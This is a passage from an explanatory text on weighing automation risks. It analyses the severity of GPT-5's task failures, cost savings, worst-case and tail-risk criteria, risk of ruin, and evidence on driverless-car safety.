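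OpenAI's GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. In the main score, a badly laid-out slide and a wrong medical diagnosis each count as one loss. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, especially the layout, its score rose by 5 percentage points. Better layout is useful, but the higher score doesn't show whether dangerous errors became rarer.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade the severity of a sample of GPT-5's losses to professionals. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic," for errors such as recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis. About 26% were "bad," meaning unusable but not dangerous. In 23%, the second expert thought the AI's work was better than the professional's. Nearly all the rest were for usable but weaker work.

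These are shares of losses, not of all tasks. GPT-5 won outright on 39% of tasks, so it lost at most 61%. If the graded sample was typical, at most about 1.8% of all its tasks, or one in 55, were catastrophic failures.

That rate affects the savings. A professional's time for one task costs $361 on average, and reviewing GPT-5's attempt costs $86. If she tries GPT-5 once and does the task herself whenever its work isn't better than hers, her average cost is about $307 ($86 for the review, 61% of $361 for the tasks she does herself, and less than a dollar for GPT-5). This saves $54 per task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

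The expected-value comparison gives a rough idea of how much that omission matters. If one task in 55 has a catastrophic result and the reviewer misses one in ten of those (an invented rate), an average harm of about $30,000 per missed result cancels the whole saving. An insulting email to a customer probably costs less than that, while a wrong diagnosis could cost far more. A fair comparison would also subtract the harm from professionals' own mistakes, which this estimate ignores.

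A better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer catastrophes. If a newer model cut its losses from 60% to 30% of tasks entirely by fixing its formatting, catastrophic errors would still occur on 1.8% of tasks, but they would make up 6% of losses instead of 3%. The model would look much better to someone who checked only the average, but more dangerous to someone who checked only the severity of losses.

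The number of tasks also limits how low a failure rate the results can establish. Even if a model produced no catastrophic output on any of the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would show only that its catastrophic rate was below about 1.4%. The mix of tasks matters too, because models won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

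### Criteria other than expected value

Expected value accounts for severity, but it is still an average. It treats a certain loss of $100 the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million, and a designer may not want to. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria. Common alternatives include choosing the design with the least bad worst case, capping the probability of an accident, and comparing designs by their average loss in the worst cases.

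They can lead to different conclusions from expected value and from each other. Suppose an ordinary slip with the arm costs $1,000 instead of $100 and the other invented figures stay the same.

| Criterion | Guidance line | Autopilot | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per operation | $120 | $100 | Autopilot |
| Worst possible loss | $1 million | $1 million | Neither |
| Probability of a $1 million accident | 1 in 50,000 | About 1 in 17,000 | Guidance line |
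| Average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 operations | About $21,000 | About $61,000 | Guidance line |

*Worst-case choice* requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows how often a new machine will fail. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that people already judge automation this way. The benefits of the AI agents they discuss, which can change records and file documents, build up gradually over many successes, while a failure can delete a company's database at once. In their view, higher average reliability won't persuade people to adopt an agent as long as a catastrophe remains plausible.

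This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. Waymo's passengers are a counterexample, since they ride in cars that could plausibly kill them. Choosing by the worst case also ignores how likely that case is. It gives no reason to prefer either of the two arm designs, because the arm can hit the table with both. For the same reason, it gives no clear reason to keep human drivers, who also kill people.

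The practical advice from Ang and colleagues is more useful. They recommend limiting the damage an agent can do, for example by isolating it from other systems and making its changes reversible. If padding on the table cut the cost of a collision from $1 million to $100,000, the expected cost would be $102 per operation with the guidance line and $46 with the autopilot. The padding would make the autopilot safer and a much better investment.

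With a *cap on accident probability*, the designer chooses the cheapest design that stays below a fixed limit. A limit of 1 in 20,000 would rule out the autopilot. The main argument for a cap is that the people who might get hurt are often not the ones who save money, and an average over both groups can hide this. A regulator who sets a cap also doesn't have to put a dollar value on a life.

A cap treats all accidents above some threshold alike, so it needs separate limits for different severities. It also has to account for volume. At 1 accident in 50,000 operations, a company that performs 1,000 a year can expect one every 50 years, while a company that performs a million can expect 20 a year. Compliance is also hard to prove, because showing that a company meets a limit of 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 operations without an accident.

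The *average loss in the worst cases*, which banks call expected shortfall, does depend on whether an accident costs $1 million or $100 million. The designer calculates it for the arm by averaging the losses from the costliest 1 in 1,000 operations. With the autopilot, 6% of those operations are $1 million collisions and the rest are ordinary slips, so the average loss is about $61,000.

The result depends on how much of the tail she includes. If she averages over all operations, she gets the expected cost, which favors the autopilot. If she includes only the worst 1 in 100,000, the average is $1 million for both designs, and she is again comparing worst cases. The measure also relies entirely on the rarest data, and a test of 1,000 operations contains only one from the worst 1 in 1,000.

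A company also has to survive its losses to benefit from a good average. Suppose a firm has $10 million in capital, and automation earns it an extra $1,000 a day but causes a $15 million loss on one day in 20,000. The expected gain is $250 a day. Over ten years, though, the firm has a 17% chance of a loss that bankrupts it, and after that it can't earn the profits that were supposed to make up for the loss. Paying an insurer $900 a day to cover the loss would reduce the expected gain to $100 a day but remove the *risk of ruin*.

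The possibility of ruin can also lead owners to take too much risk. If they lose only the firm's $10 million and its creditors or victims bear the other $5 million, the owners' expected loss is $500 a day instead of $750. They might then accept automation that costs society more than it earns.

A driverless car company that counts only compensation and repairs can greatly underestimate what a crash will cost it. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programs. For the public, the loss of one company matters less if others can still provide the service.

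### What extreme caution costs

Rejecting a safer technology also leads to deaths. Kalra and Paddock warn that a test can fail to show that driverless cars are better than human drivers even when they are, which would delay their introduction and needlessly prolong the risks from human driving. When they wrote, about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

In an earlier safety update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving over 4 million miles a week. If that is right, suspending the service for a year would lead to about 46 additional serious-injury crashes.

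The estimate assumes that average human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles. Teoh and colleagues point out that many driverless trips have nobody in the car, so some of those miles might not have been driven otherwise. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty and a private driver would not have driven them, the 95% reduction in serious crashes would fall to about 91% per mile of useful travel, and the 82% reduction that Waymo reports for all injury crashes would fall to about 70%. An empty car also has no occupants to injure. The benefit is smaller still for a passenger who would otherwise have driven sober and alert, because the human average includes drunk and tired drivers.

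Even so, waiting for proof can be the more dangerous choice. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a driverless fleet would halve deaths in her city and a 20% chance that it would raise them by half. If 100 people die each year with human drivers, the expected number with the fleet is 70 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150), so each year of delay means 30 more deaths on average. Under worst-case choice, she would keep the human drivers, because 150 deaths are worse than 100.

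She could instead let the fleet handle a tenth of the driving. The expected saving would then be 3 lives a year, and the worst result would be 5 more deaths. She would also start to learn from injury crashes which of her two guesses was right. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot programs and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

How a regulator should react to a single bad crash depends on its cause. Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video." That is sound advice about crash rates, but cars in one fleet often run the same software, so one crash can reveal a fault that thousands of them share. The regulator then needs to know how often the conditions that triggered the crash will recur, which she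 can't learn from the fleet's average crash rate.
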